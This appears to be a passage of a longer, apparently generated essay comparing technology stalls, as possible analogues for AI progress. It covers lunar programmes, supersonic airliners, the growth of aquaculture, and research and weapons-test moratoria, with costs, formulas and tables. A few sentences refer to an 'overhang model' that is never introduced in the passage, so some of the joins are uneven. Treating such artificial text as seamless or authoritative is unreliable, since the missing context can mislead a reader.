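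Two Long March-10 rockets will launch the capsule and the lander separately, so the plan needs no equivalent of the Saturn V. The two craft will dock in lunar orbit, and two of the three astronauts will go down to the surface. In Xinhua's *China unveils detailed plan for manned moon landing* (2026), the chief designer, Wang Xiang, says that this approach suits China's existing technology and infrastructure. In February 2026 engineers flew a low-altitude test of the rocket and tested the capsule's escape system in flight. By late November the Long March-10 had not yet made a full test flight, but the project was on schedule, according to Xinhua's *China steadily advances lunar exploration endeavors* (2026), which relays the space agency's own account.

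### Faster or cheaper than Apollo?

Dreier (2026) estimates in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* that Apollo had cost about $290 billion in 2025 dollars by its first landing, and that Artemis will have cost about $105 billion by its first landing.

| | Apollo | Artemis | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public commitment | May 1961 | December 2017 | 2023 |
| First crew to reach the Moon | December 1968 (7.6 years) | April 2026 (8.3 years) | by 2030 |
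| First landing | July 1969 (8.2 years) | 2028, planned (10 to 11 years) | by 2030, planned (about 7 years) |
| Cost to first landing | about $290 billion | about $105 billion, projected | no comparable figure |

Even if Artemis keeps to its present schedule, it will take longer than Apollo did. Counting from 2004, when George W. Bush's plan began, it will take three times as long. China may be slightly faster than Apollo, but the comparison makes it look faster than it is, because work on the rocket and capsule had begun before the announcement.

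Artemis looks much cheaper than Apollo, but only part of the saving comes from better technology. Dreier's figure for Artemis starts in 2017, so it leaves out more than a decade of NASA spending on Orion. Apollo also had to build launch pads and control rooms that Artemis inherited. SpaceX and Blue Origin are putting their own money into the landers, which reduces NASA's spending but not the total cost.

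A single Artemis flight is no cheaper than an Apollo flight was. NASA estimated the cost of Apollo 17 at about $450 million at the time. Adjusted for inflation at the average rate for the whole Apollo program, that is about $5 billion today. This is probably too high, because a dollar bought less in 1972 than in the years when most of the program's money was spent. The $4.2 billion for an Artemis launch is in the same range and does not include a lander. SLS can also send only about 27 tonnes to the Moon, compared with more than 45 for the Saturn V.

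This is far from the jump in the simple overhang model. If the relevant input had improved by 20% a year for fifty years, the model would predict a gain of about 9,000 times. Computers improved by far more than that, but most of Apollo's expense was in engineering and building very large machines that were then thrown away. Launch was the one important input that became much cheaper, but that happened late, and NASA still sends its lunar crews up on a rocket designed around Shuttle parts.

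Artemis has also had much less money than Apollo, which spent about $35 billion a year on the way to its first landing. Artemis will have averaged about $10 billion. On that budget, taking two or three years longer is not such a poor result, and NASA might well have been faster with Apollo's funding. The new landers could still greatly expand what a mission can do. SpaceX is designing Starship to carry far more to the surface than Apollo's lander, which kept two people alive for three days. Neither of the two companies building landers has landed one on the Moon yet.

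### Sensible, or a waste?

Slate Star Codex's *Promising The Moon* (2014) argues that the stall is unsurprising, because technology improves in the directions that someone will pay for. Governments paid for the landings to beat Russia, and by 2014 nobody had found another compelling reason to go. The essay adds that people hadn't even finished colonising Antarctica, which is a better place to live in every way.

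The Soviet Union gave up its Moon rocket in the 1970s after four failed launches, and for decades no other government or rich individual tried to go. If there had been much to gain from the Moon, the American decision to stop would probably not have kept all of them from going.

Isaacman sees the same history as a loss. Cowing (2026), in *Comments By NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman On 23 October 2026*, gives the text of a speech in which Isaacman blames inertia, misplaced priorities and "decades of decisions", some of them NASA's own, for letting China come so close. He contrasts this with the nine months between the first crewed Apollo flight and the first landing, and promises not to preserve old technology to please suppliers. He is arguing for his own programme, but the record supports him on waste. NASA cancelled three landings to save very little, and later governments spent billions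 on lunar hardware that their successors cancelled.

Scholl blames Apollo itself, arguing that the race left behind a bureaucracy and contractors with no reason to care about cost, and that they held spaceflight back for fifty years. He sells privately developed aircraft, so he has an interest in this conclusion. His main example, SpaceX, also supports it less well than he suggests, because the company relied heavily on NASA contracts in its early years. Scholl does accept the government as a customer, provided it doesn't write the specifications. His account reasonably explains why launch costs stayed high, but he can't show that they would have fallen sooner without Apollo.

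The first reading seems right about 1972, when the US government had achieved its political purpose and had no further use for crewed lunar flights. It doesn't explain why returning took so long once presidents wanted to, and on that question Isaacman and Scholl are more convincing. Rivalry with China only partly explains the restart, because Artemis began six years before China announced a date for its own crewed landing. The rivalry has more to do with the hurry since then.

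Lunar flight still depends on politicians' priorities. NASA is short of some of the skills it needs, according to GAO's *NASA* (2026), a review by congressional auditors. The White House's 2027 budget request would cut NASA's funding by more than 20%.

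## Supersonic airliners: a stall from cost, noise and law

Governments paid for the first supersonic airliners partly for prestige, as they had with Apollo. But unlike Apollo, the airliners also needed airlines to buy them and passengers to pay the fares. Only two types ever carried paying passengers, the Anglo-French Concorde and the Soviet Tu-144, and no other supersonic airliner has replaced Concorde since it retired in 2003.

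Airliners got faster for decades until the jets of the late 1950s, such as the Boeing 707. Today's airliners cruise at roughly the same speed, about 80 to 85% of the speed of sound. People cite this well-known plateau as an analogue for AI progress. But air travel as a whole did not stall. New airliners burn roughly half as much fuel per seat as those of the late 1960s, and far more people fly.

### Why speed costs fuel

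An aircraft flying slower than sound sends out pressure waves that start moving the air ahead aside before the wings arrive. Above Mach 1, the speed of sound, the aircraft outruns its pressure waves, which pile up into shock waves. Making shock waves takes energy for as long as the aircraft stays supersonic. Engineers call the extra resistance wave drag, and they reduce it by making the aircraft long and thin.

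The lift-to-drag ratio measures how much weight the aircraft holds up for each unit of drag that the engines must overcome. It is about 17 for a Boeing 747 and was about 7 for Concorde at Mach 2. Dietrich Küchemann, whose research shaped Concorde's wing, had a rule of thumb for the best ratio that designers could hope for at Mach number M:

best lift-to-drag ratio ≈ 4(M + 3) / M

This gives 18 at Mach 0.85 and 10 at Mach 2, so even a well-designed supersonic airliner has a large disadvantage.

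The fuel needed for a flight then follows from the work the engines do against drag:

fuel per seat = (weight per seat × distance) ÷ (lift-to-drag ratio × engine efficiency × energy per kilogram of fuel)

Distance and the energy in the fuel are the same for both aircraft, so only the other terms matter. For a flight from London to New York, the approximate figures are:

| | Concorde | Boeing 747 | Effect on Concorde's fuel per seat |
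|---|---|---|---|
| Average weight in flight, per seat | 1.45 tonnes | 0.70 tonnes | × 2.1 |
| Lift-to-drag ratio | 7.1 | 17 | × 2.4 |
| Engine efficiency in cruise | 40% | 32% | × 0.8 |
| Combined | | | × 4 |

As a check, each aircraft burned roughly 78 tonnes of fuel on this route. Concorde had 100 seats and a 747 of the time had about 370, so Concorde burned about 3.7 times as much fuel per seat (780 kilograms against 210).

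Concorde's engines were more efficient in cruise than the 747's. The aircraft's problems were drag and weight, and much of the weight was the fuel it needed to overcome the drag. Passengers and cargo made up only about 6% of its take-off weight, compared with 20% for a 747. With 2% less range, it could not have crossed the Atlantic.

Those engines were also very loud at take-off, because they produced thrust with a narrow, fast jet of exhaust. A quiet engine moves a lot of air slowly through a wide fan, but a wide fan causes too much drag at Mach 2.

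The sonic boom is a separate noise problem. *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight*, from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2026), explains that shock waves from different parts of the aircraft merge on their way down into two sharp pressure jumps, one from the nose and one from the tail. The boom follows the aircraft for as long as it flies faster than sound, so everyone under that part of the route hears it. Concorde's boom raised the pressure on the ground by about 2 pounds per square foot, only a thousandth of atmospheric pressure, but so suddenly that it sounded like thunder.

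### Three programmes

In 1959 a British government committee recommended building a supersonic airliner. It expected development to cost $2 billion to $3 billion in today's money and thought airlines might buy 150 to 500 aircraft. Britain and France agreed to build one together in 1962, under a treaty that gave neither country a way to withdraw. By 1973 spending had reached about five times the original estimate. Britain had come to regret the project, but France, which cared more about prestige and industrial development than profit, did not want to cancel it.

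President Kennedy announced an American programme in June 1963, the day after the airline Pan Am reserved six Concordes. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, doubted that such an aircraft could ever make a profit. He kept postponing decisions, partly in the hope that aircraft technology would catch up. This was in effect a hope for an overhang, but none appeared in time. Boeing won the contract at the end of 1966 with a design whose wings swung back for fast flight. The swing-wing mechanism made the aircraft too heavy, and Boeing dropped it in 1968.

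By then, the boom had become a political issue. In 1964 the government had flown supersonic aircraft over Oklahoma City to test residents' reactions, and 27% said they could not accept repeated booms. The physicist William Shurcliff founded a league against the sonic boom in 1967, and environmental groups took up the cause. In late 1969 the government imposed a stricter limit on engine noise, which required heavier engines and a heavier wing. The projected aircraft would have weighed 100,000 pounds more than a 747, carried two-thirds as many passengers and cost twice as much. Boeing told officials that it did not plan to produce the aircraft. Congress ended the funding in 1971, after the government had spent more than $800 million and Boeing had built only a wooden mock-up.

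The Soviet Tu-144 first flew in December 1968, about two months before Concorde. To stay supersonic, it had to run its afterburners continuously, which burned extra fuel in the exhaust. The cabin was so loud that passengers communicated by passing notes. A Tu-144 crashed at the 1973 Paris air show, and the Soviet airline Aeroflot carried passengers on the plane for only about seven months, in 1977 and 1978.

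In 1973 the FAA banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States without special permission. According to the FAA's own history, researchers at the time could not identify an acceptable level of sonic boom, so the rule limited speed instead of noise. An oil crisis that year raised fuel prices.

Concorde entered service in 1976. Airlines had once held options on more than 100, but nearly all cancelled. British Airways and Air France, both state-owned, took 14 at a steep discount, and the British and French governments ended production in 1979. The aircraft lost money in almost every one of their first five years, even excluding their purchase price. British Airways had expected each to fly 7.5 hours a day, but they averaged 2.6.

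British Airways later made an operating profit on Concorde by raising fares and cutting nearly every route except London to New York. In 2000 an Air France Concorde crashed, and the rest stayed on the ground for over a year while engineers modified them. When they returned, air travel had slumped after the attacks of September 2001. Air France wanted to stop flying Concorde, which would have nearly doubled what British Airways paid for maintenance and parts, so British Airways stopped too.

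### How much the ban explains

The American executive order that began the recent reform, *Leading the World in Supersonic Flight* (Federal Register, 2025), says regulations have "grounded the promise of supersonic flight over land" for more than fifty years. This is true, but the ban doesn't explain why Concorde failed, because it left the oceans open and Concorde was designed with the Atlantic in mind. Only the London to New York route ever made money, and even there the airlines had trouble filling seats in 2003.

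The order of events also suggests that the ban was not the main cause. Congress had ended the American programme two years before the ban, and Boeing had already lost interest. By the end of the 1960s, most people in the industry expected governments to forbid sonic booms over land. Concorde's British manufacturer still projected sales of up to 200 to 250 aircraft, compared with a top estimate of 500 in 1959. The expected loss of land routes might therefore explain a fall of about half. The rest of the fall, from 200 or more to 14, came mainly from high costs and weak demand on routes that were still legal. Both forecasts came from people who wanted the aircraft built, so this division between the causes is approximate.

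The Soviet government also gave up on its supersonic airliner, the Tu-144, which was unreliable and used far too much fuel. It did so even though it could ignore complaints about noise, since the plane's passenger route from Moscow to Alma-Ata (now Almaty) ran almost entirely over Soviet territory.

The ban could still have discouraged successors. A manufacturer must spread billions in development costs over its sales, and routes such as New York to Los Angeles would have added sales. But the FAA also made clear in 1978 that it would not certify a new supersonic aircraft that exceeded the airport noise limits for ordinary airliners, and this applies even to aircraft that fly supersonic only over water. In the 1990s NASA and several manufacturers worked on the technology for a 300-seat, Mach 2.4 airliner meant for ocean routes. They ended the work in 1999, when the airliner looked unlikely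 to meet the noise limits that would apply by the time it flew, or to match the cost per seat of ordinary jets.

### Passengers who were fast enough already

Perhaps airlines stopped buying speed because passengers already had enough of it. *Demand Heterogeneity and Technology Evolution* (Adner and Levinthal, 2001) models this idea in a computer simulation. Each simulated customer has a minimum level of performance, below which a product is useless at any price, and a maximum price they would pay for a product that just meets it. Each improvement beyond the minimum is worth less to the customer than the last. Once a product is well past what most people need, they are "technologically satisfied", and companies can hardly charge extra for making it better.

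This doesn't predict a stall, because satisfied customers still choose the better of two products at the same price, so competition forces companies to keep improving. Adner and Levinthal expected performance to rise while price stayed stable, and found this in personal computers, whose computing power more than quadrupled between 1992 and 1996 while the average price stayed around $2,000.

Chips improved every year at about the same cost, but raising an airliner's speed from Mach 0.85 to Mach 2 quadruples its fuel bill. If customers will take a better product only when it costs no more, a company has no reason to offer an expensive improvement, and that measure of performance can stop rising. Adner and Levinthal did not discuss such a case, but this extension of their argument fits airliners well. Airlines competed on cheaper improvements, such as better seats and in-flight entertainment.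 In 2000 British Airways put flat beds in business class, which made the slower flight easier to sleep through.

Some passengers still wanted faster flights. Concorde saved about three and a half hours between London and New York and burned about 570 kilograms more fuel per seat. At an assumed price of $800 a tonne, the extra fuel costs about $460, or $130 for each hour saved, which plenty of business travellers would pay. But Concorde also cost twice as much to buy as a 747 and had just over a quarter of the seats. It needed about twice the maintenance of other airliners and sat on the ground most of the day. Adner and Levinthal point out that a few customers who will pay a lot for a crude product can support its early development, as printing firms did when they bought the first photocopiers before offices wanted them. Supersonic travel had customers like these, but too few to pay for developing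 a large airliner.

### The return since 2024

Boom Supersonic, which Blake Scholl founded in 2014, built a one-third-scale test aircraft called XB-1 that first flew in March 2024 and passed Mach 1 in January 2025. XB-1 carried only a pilot and used three engines of a 1950s type, so better engines do not explain its flights. National Geographic's *Supersonic Flight Didn't End With Concorde. It's (Quietly) Coming Back* (2026) says Boom hopes to use what it learned to build a full-size airliner within a few years.

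On 10 February 2025 XB-1 flew faster than sound without its boom reaching the ground, using a technique called Mach cutoff. Sound travels at about 340 metres per second in mild air near the ground, but at only about 295 in the cold air where airliners cruise. An aircraft flying at 330 metres per second is supersonic at that height (Mach 1.12) but would be subsonic near the ground. Its shock waves bend back upwards as they descend into warmer air. In still air, Mach cutoff works up to about Mach 1.15 (340 ÷ 295). Flying from New York to Los Angeles at that speed would save a little over an hour compared with an ordinary jet, about half of what Mach 1.7 would save.

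NASA is trying to soften the boom instead. Its X-59, built by Lockheed Martin, has a very long nose and a shape that keeps the shock waves from merging, so people on the ground should hear a thump rather than a boom. The aircraft first flew in October 2025 and went supersonic on 5 June 2026 (NASA, *Supersonic!*, 2026). A week later it reached Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet, the conditions NASA had planned for its tests (Ryan, *NASA X-59 Hits Planned Supersonic Test Conditions*, 2026). NASA next plans to fly it over American communities and ask residents what they heard.

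The law is changing more slowly than the White House wanted. The executive order of 6 June 2025 told the FAA to repeal the overland ban within 180 days, propose permanent noise standards within 18 months and finish them within 24. The FAA announced its proposal to repeal the ban only on 30 June 2026, nearly seven months after the repeal itself was due. The announcement, *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Supersonic Flight Is Coming* (FAA, 2026), promised a second proposal, on take-off and landing noise, later in the year, but it does not seem to have appeared by early December. The FAA aims to finalise both rules by mid-2027, according to AVweb's *FAA Proposes New Rules For Civil Supersonic Flight*. *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes a parallel bill in Congress.

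The proposal would allow supersonic flight over land if the boom raises the pressure on the ground by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot, about one-eighteenth of Concorde's. The FAA picked this number from measurements of successful Mach cutoff flights and of distant Concorde booms in New England that nobody could hear. Operators could propose their own ways to show compliance, subject to the FAA's approval, according to *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights*, by another law firm, Beveridge & Diamond. In practice, early operators would have to use Mach cutoff and fly not far above Mach 1. Aircraft like the X-59, which quiet the boom without eliminating it, would still be banned from supersonic flight over land if they exceeded the limit, because the FAA thinks they need more research. The FAA doesn't expect any manufacturer to seek certification until the airport noise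 rule exists.

### Orders, engines and money

Boom's planned airliner, Overture, would carry 60 to 80 passengers at Mach 1.7. In 2020 the company was still aiming for Mach 2.2, according to Warwick's *FAA Proposes Airport Noise Standards For Supersonic Aircraft*. Boom has advertised 130 orders and pre-orders from American Airlines, United and Japan Airlines, but 95 of those are options. Airlines also held more than 100 options on Concorde before dropping them.

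In October 2026 Scott Kirby, United's chief executive, said of Boom's 2029 target for its Overture airliner, "It's not going to happen in '29" (EconoTimes, *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic's Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target*, 2026).

The main obstacle has been the engine. Rolls-Royce stopped working with Boom in 2022, and the other large manufacturers were not interested, presumably because they expected to sell too few engines. Boom decided to develop its own, Symphony. In November 2026 Boom first ran a prototype of the core, the central part that compresses air and burns fuel. *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core* (Kardoudi, 2026) reports that the same core will go into gas turbines that generate electricity for AI data centres, and that these turbines will come before the aircraft engine.

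Boom presents the turbines as a way to pay for the airliner and gain experience with the engine. It raised $300 million when it launched them in December 2025, but had earlier estimated Overture's development cost at $6 billion to $8 billion. Slashdot's *Supersonic Airliner In Doubt As Company Shifts to Powering AI Data Centers* (2026) summarises press doubts about the plan. The turbines give Boom a market for its engine outside the airlines, but if that business grows large enough, the company may have less reason to build the airliner.

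The technology for supersonic airliners has improved since the 1960s, and air traffic has grown many times over. Engineers can now test thousands of shapes on a computer, whereas Concorde's designers needed wind tunnels and more than 5,000 hours of test flights. Carbon-fibre composites are lighter than aluminium and tolerate more heat, and turbine blades can run hotter.

None of this has yet produced a large improvement in speed or cost. XB-1 and X-59 are slower than Concorde, and the planned Overture would be too. Küchemann's rule gives a best lift-to-drag ratio of 11 at Mach 1.7, only slightly above the 10 it gives at Mach 2. The better inputs also improved ordinary airliners, so a supersonic aircraft now competes with much cheaper rivals than the 747 of 1976. The wide fans that saved those airliners the most fuel are of little use above Mach 1. Nobody will know Overture's operating cost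 per seat until Boom has built the aircraft.

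## Aquaculture: a stall until techniques and demand arrived

Supersonic airliners lost to a cheaper rival that kept improving. Fish farming also had a cheaper rival, wild fish, and stayed small for most of its history. Aquaculture (the farming of fish, shellfish and seaweed) only began to grow quickly in the second half of the twentieth century, when farmers were learning to breed and feed many more species and the wild catch was approaching its limit.

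### Ancient ponds

*The Anthropology of Aquaculture* (Costa-Pierce, 2022) collects the early evidence of fish farming. Fish bones from Jiahu, in central China, suggest that people there kept carp in enclosed water about 8,000 years ago. An Egyptian tomb relief from around 2000 BC shows a nobleman fishing in what looks like an artificial tank with a drain. About 2,500 years ago, the Chinese statesman Fan Li wrote a manual on carp farming that covered pond layout, breeding and the care of young fish. Rich Romans kept fish in private ponds, some of them ruinously expensive. In medieval Europe, Christians could eat fish but not meat on about 130 days a year, and monasteries dug carp ponds across much of the continent.

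One of these systems, a network of ponds, canals and wetlands in the Bolivian Amazon, covered at least 525 square kilometres. But nobody has world output figures for most of this period, so the length and flatness of the stall are partly guesswork. Vaclav Smil, who writes about long-run trends in energy and food, reports in IEEE Spectrum that the annual harvest at the end of the stall, about half a century ago, was only some 3.4 million tonnes, nearly all of it in East Asia. If the world had farmed 10,000 tonnes a year in Roman times (an invented number), output would have grown by about 0.3% a year to reach that level.

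### Why catching fish was cheaper

Hakai Magazine's *Big Fish* (2020) attributes aquaculture's slow start to its cost and risk. Wild fish feed themselves, so a fisherman pays only to catch them, while a fish farmer has to pay for the pond, young fish, feed and guarding, and can still lose everything to disease. Fishing also kept getting more productive, as steam and then diesel engines took boats farther out and sonar helped crews find fish.

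Carp were the main exception. They eat plants and other cheap food, survive in poor water, and tolerate long journeys. Common carp also breed in ponds, but most of the other carp species that Chinese farmers raised spawn only in flowing rivers, so farmers had to catch wild fry (newly hatched fish) and carry them to their ponds. A Chinese book of 1243 describes people moving carp fry in bamboo baskets.

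A rough formula shows why one improvement was often not enough:

cost per kilogram sold = (young fish + feed price × feed needed per kilogram of growth + other costs) ÷ share of fish that survive

This assumes that the fish that die do so late, after eating most of their feed. Suppose that for each kilogram of growth, young fish cost $0.30 and other costs besides feed come to $1.50, and that feed costs $1.50 a kilogram. If a fish needs three kilograms of feed to gain one, and half the fish die, each kilogram of surviving fish costs the farmer $12.60. Better feed that cuts the requirement to 1.2 kilograms lowers that cost to $7.20. Better disease control that keeps 90% of the fish alive lowers it to $7.00. Both together lower it to $4.00. If wild fish sell for $6.00 a kilogram, the farm is profitable only with both improvements.

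Techniques like these are complementary, meaning each is more useful when the others are present. A farmer who lacks one may have little use for the rest, so the technology can look stalled while people are making progress on its parts.

### The missing techniques

Controlled breeding came first for many species. Fish often don't spawn in captivity because ponds lack the signals, such as a rising river, that trigger spawning in the wild. In the 1930s, researchers in Brazil got fish to spawn by injecting them with pituitary extracts from other fish. Chinese researchers used hormone injections to breed silver and bighead carp in 1958. Hatcheries could then supply fry to ponds far from any suitable river. Controlled breeding also let farmers choose the parents, and Norwegian breeders have since produced salmon that grow more than twice as fast as wild salmon when both are farmed.

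Many sea fish and shrimp hatch so small that they cannot eat ordinary feed. In Japan, Motosaku Fujinaga bred kuruma shrimp in the 1930s and raised the larvae on single-celled algae. Japanese hatcheries later learned to mass-produce rotifers, animals a fraction of a millimetre long, as a first food for sea bream. Live larval feed opened the way to farming shrimp, sea bream and sea bass. Salmon farmers did not need live feed, because young salmon hatch with a large yolk and are big enough to eat dry feed when the yolk runs out.

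Early trout and salmon farmers often fed their stock minced fish or slaughterhouse waste, which spoiled quickly and fouled the water. Dry pellets could be stored, shipped and fed by machine. Smil reports that the best salmon farms now need only 1.2 kilograms of feed for each kilogram of growth. Pellets also let manufacturers replace some of the fishmeal with crops. According to the OECD's *Fish and other aquatic products for human consumption*, farms will use about 11 million tonnes of oilseed meal in 2035, compared with 5.3 million tonnes of fishmeal.

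Plastics let farmers raise fish in the sea. Nylon nets do not rot, and rings of polyethylene pipe float and bend with the waves. In 1970 the brothers Ove and Sivert Grøntvedt put young salmon in a floating net pen off the Norwegian island of Hitra. A pen needs no land or pumps, since the current brings oxygen and carries away the waste, which can cause problems elsewhere.

Crowded fish spread disease quickly. Norwegian salmon farmers used nearly 50 tonnes of antibiotics in 1987. Vaccines cut annual use to about a tonne by the mid-1990s, even though the farms were producing several times as many fish. Shrimp farmers have had less success, and Hakai Magazine reports that disease can destroy 40% or more of the world's farmed shrimp in a year.

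### Fifty years of growth

Smil calculates that the world farmed 36 times as much in 2018 as in 1968. The annual growth rate over those fifty years is

36^(1/50) − 1 = 0.074

or about 7%. His own tonnages, 3.4 million and 114 million, give a ratio nearer 34, but the annual rate is still about 7%. Over the same period meat production grew 3.5 times and the distance that airline passengers flew grew about 24 times. The wild catch rose until the late 1980s and has stayed at roughly 90 million tonnes since.

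Farms produced about 142 million tonnes in 2024, or 103 million without seaweed and other algae, compared with a wild catch of 92 million, according to the latest figures from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), reported in WeAreAquaculture's *Aquaculture production passes 100 million tonnes for first time, says FAO* (2026). Farmed production of aquatic animals overtook the wild catch in 2021 according to FAO's latest report, or in 2022 according to its previous one, *The State of World Fisheries and Aquaculture 2024* (2024).

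| Period | Farmed output (million tonnes) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 to 2000 | about 3.3 to 43 | about 8% |
| 2000 to 2022 | 43 to 131 | 5.2% |
| 2022 to 2024 | 131 to 142 | about 4% |
| 2024 to 2035, projected, without algae | 103 to 121 | about 1.5% |

The fifty-year average doesn't hide a jump, since the shorter periods don't show one. Output more than doubled in the 1970s and grew somewhat faster in the next two decades. Even in the 1990s, farmed animal production grew by only 9% to 10% a year. A discontinuity would have meant decades of such growth in a year or two. Instead, the growth rate rose from almost nothing to a doubling every ten years and stayed high for decades.

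The techniques arrived over about sixty years, and each species needed a different set, so farming did not become feasible for all species at once. Expansion was also slow because it required digging ponds and training workers, and because a salmon takes three or four years to mature. The OECD expects growth to slow because of stricter environmental rules and a shortage of good new sites.

### Demand or invention

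Costa-Pierce thinks demand drove aquaculture's early history. From seven case studies on several continents, he concludes that societies developed aquaculture whenever they wanted more seafood than their local waters could provide. The monastery ponds fit this well. But all seven places had taken up aquaculture, so the case studies cannot show how many societies ran short of fish and never farmed any. For the modern boom, he also credits science and engineering, high export prices and cheaper shipping.

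Inventions may instead have made farmed fish cheaper, leading people to buy more. Price data would help to separate the two explanations, since prices rise with output when demand leads but fall as output grows when invention leads. Invention seems to have led for salmon, whose inflation-adjusted price fell by roughly two-thirds between the mid-1980s and the early 2000s while output grew more than tenfold. For farmed fish in general, the OECD finds that prices rose rapidly after 2000, peaked in 2019 and have fallen since, which suggests that demand was the stronger force for most of this century. But the average price also rises when farmers switch to expensive species such as shrimp, so a price series for each species, going back to the 1970s, would be a much better test.

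The timing doesn't fit the demand explanation well, because farmed output more than doubled in the 1970s, while the wild catch was still rising. Demand could still have exceeded supply in particular places. For example, a bigger catch off Peru, most of which went into fishmeal, did not give families in inland China more fish to eat.

Invention alone was not enough either. Chinese researchers bred the river carps in 1958, but China's output grew rapidly only after the economic reforms that began in 1978, which gave farmers more freedom to run their own ponds and sell the fish. Cod farming had demand but lacked reliable techniques. After the Newfoundland cod fishery collapsed in 1992, buyers were short of cod and Norwegian companies invested heavily in farming it. But larvae died in large numbers, the fish matured too early, and most of the companies had given up by the early 2010s. In 2021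 Smil described cod farming as even less advanced than tuna farming, which was only beginning.

The available techniques seem to have determined which species people could farm, but demand and the freedom to sell had more influence on when and where they farmed them.

### Permits

By 2000 farmers everywhere could buy the same pellets, nets and vaccines. FAO's figures for farmed animals show how differently countries used them:

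| Country | 2000 (thousand tonnes) | 2022 (thousand tonnes) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 21,522 | 52,884 | 4.2% |
| Norway | 491 | 1,648 | 5.7% |
| Chile | 392 | 1,509 | 6.3% |
| United States | 457 | 478 | 0.2% |

Regulation in itself did not stop aquaculture from growing. Norway has required licences since 1973, and since 2017 it has let salmon farms expand only where parasites from the farms do little harm to wild salmon, but companies there know which licence they need.

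No law sets out a single route to approval for aquaculture farms in American federal waters, which usually begin three miles from shore. The fisheries agency, NOAA, issued rules for farms in the Gulf of Mexico in 2016. Federal courts struck them down, holding that a law about fishing did not give the agency power to regulate aquaculture.

The company Ocean Era wanted to put one net pen about 40 miles off Sarasota, Florida. Getting approval from 12 federal and state agencies took eight years, according to *Stronger America Through Seafood Launches Campaign* (Ohlemeier, 2026), a press release from an industry campaign. Conservation groups challenged the project after its initial approval in 2020. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a permit in May 2025, a month after President Trump ordered the deregulation of aquaculture (Saving Seafood, 2025). The last approval came in 2026.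 The pen will raise a single batch of red drum and is "maybe 1 percent the size of a commercial fish farm," Ocean Era's chief executive wrote in a post quoted in SeafoodSource's *Ocean Era receives final permit for red drum demo off Florida coast*. *An offshore Gulf fish farm gets approval from federal regulators* (Newborn, 2026) reports that it could still be a while before anyone builds the pen. Ocean Era's permit is the only entry on the EPA's list of discharge permits for Gulf fish farms (*Region 4 Gulf of America Offshore Aquaculture NPDES Permits*).

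The government is now trying to speed up aquaculture development. In August 2026, NOAA asked the public where it should look for new farming areas (Ohlemeier, 2026, *NOAA Seeking Public Comments*). In September, a California commission allowed a company to proceed with plans for the country's largest kelp farm, six miles offshore (Taxin, 2026, *California officials allow plans for the country's biggest kelp farm*). A bill before Congress, the Marine Aquaculture Research for America Act, would create a framework for commercial-scale demonstration farms. As of October 2026, no commercial farm was operating in federal waters.

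Permit problems account for the lack of farms in federal waters better than they account for the flat national total. American output peaked at about 608,000 tonnes in 2004 and then fell, but none of the decline came from offshore farms, because there were none. Much of the industry raised catfish in ponds on land, and those farmers faced cheap imports from Vietnam and rising feed costs. Even with easier permits, offshore farms might struggle to compete, since Norway and Chile grow nearly all their salmon in sheltered coastal waters, where pens are cheaper to build and reach.

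Environmental groups and coastal fishermen oppose the offshore farms because they think the risks are too great. The delays have had little effect on American shoppers so far, because the United States imports up to 85% of its seafood, much of it from farms in countries that allowed them.

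## Bans, moratoria and arms treaties: stalls made by decision

Some technologies stalled because people decided to stop working on them. Five naval powers agreed in 1922 to stop building battleships, three governments stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958, and biologists postponed a class of genetic experiments in 1974. These stalls have clear dates, and the people who stopped mostly knew how to continue, so they are good places to look for work that accumulated during a ban. Nuclear power is a less clear case, because most countries never banned it and the rules tightened over many years. No American law forbids offshore fish farms either, but the permits have been too hard to get.

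### The recombinant DNA pause

In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed that they could join DNA from different organisms and copy this "recombinant DNA" in bacteria. Some biologists worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, or that would put DNA from animal viruses into them.

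The pause lasted about seven months, and historians know of no laboratory that broke it. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume the work under rules that matched precautions to risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued detailed guidelines in June 1976. Riskier experiments required sealed laboratories, weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, or both.

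Most molecular biology continued during the pause, including recombinant work outside the two categories. Progress was fast afterwards. Genentech, which Boyer co-founded in 1976, made a human hormone in bacteria in 1977 and human insulin in 1978. But this looks like the ordinary growth of a powerful new technique, since other inputs had little time to improve during the seven-month pause.

The NIH guidelines probably delayed research more than the pause did. In 1978 a Harvard team working on the human insulin gene had to take its experiment to Porton Down, a British military research site, to find a secure enough laboratory. Genentech largely avoided the restrictions because it built its insulin genes chemically instead of copying them from human cells. The NIH began loosening the rules in 1979, as experiments continued without accidents. By the early 1980s most experiments were exempt or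 needed only ordinary precautions.

Conditions were unusually favourable for the pause. Few laboratories had the necessary skills, many of them depended on the same funder, and the scientists who asked for the pause were giving up their own time. The pause did not restrain secret programmes. At about the same time, the Soviet Union set up an organisation that went on to use genetic engineering in biological weapons.

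### The nuclear test moratorium

In the mid-1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested more nuclear weapons every year, and people became alarmed about radioactive fallout from explosions above ground. The Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it was stopping its tests. President Eisenhower replied in August that the United States would stop for a year if the other two did the same. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, show from declassified documents that Eisenhower had long wanted a halt to improve America's image, while the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission wanted to keep testing.

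All three countries hurried to test before the halt began on 31 October. The United States carried out 37 tests in Nevada in the last seven weeks. Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* gives the annual counts:

| Year | United States | Soviet Union | Others | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 18 | 6 | 0 | 24 |
| 1956 | 18 | 9 | 6 | 33 |
| 1957 | 32 | 16 | 7 | 55 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 | 5 | 116 |
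| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 | 2 | 71 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 | 3 | 178 |
| 1963 | 47 | 0 | 3 | 50 |
| 1964 | 45 | 9 | 6 | 60 |

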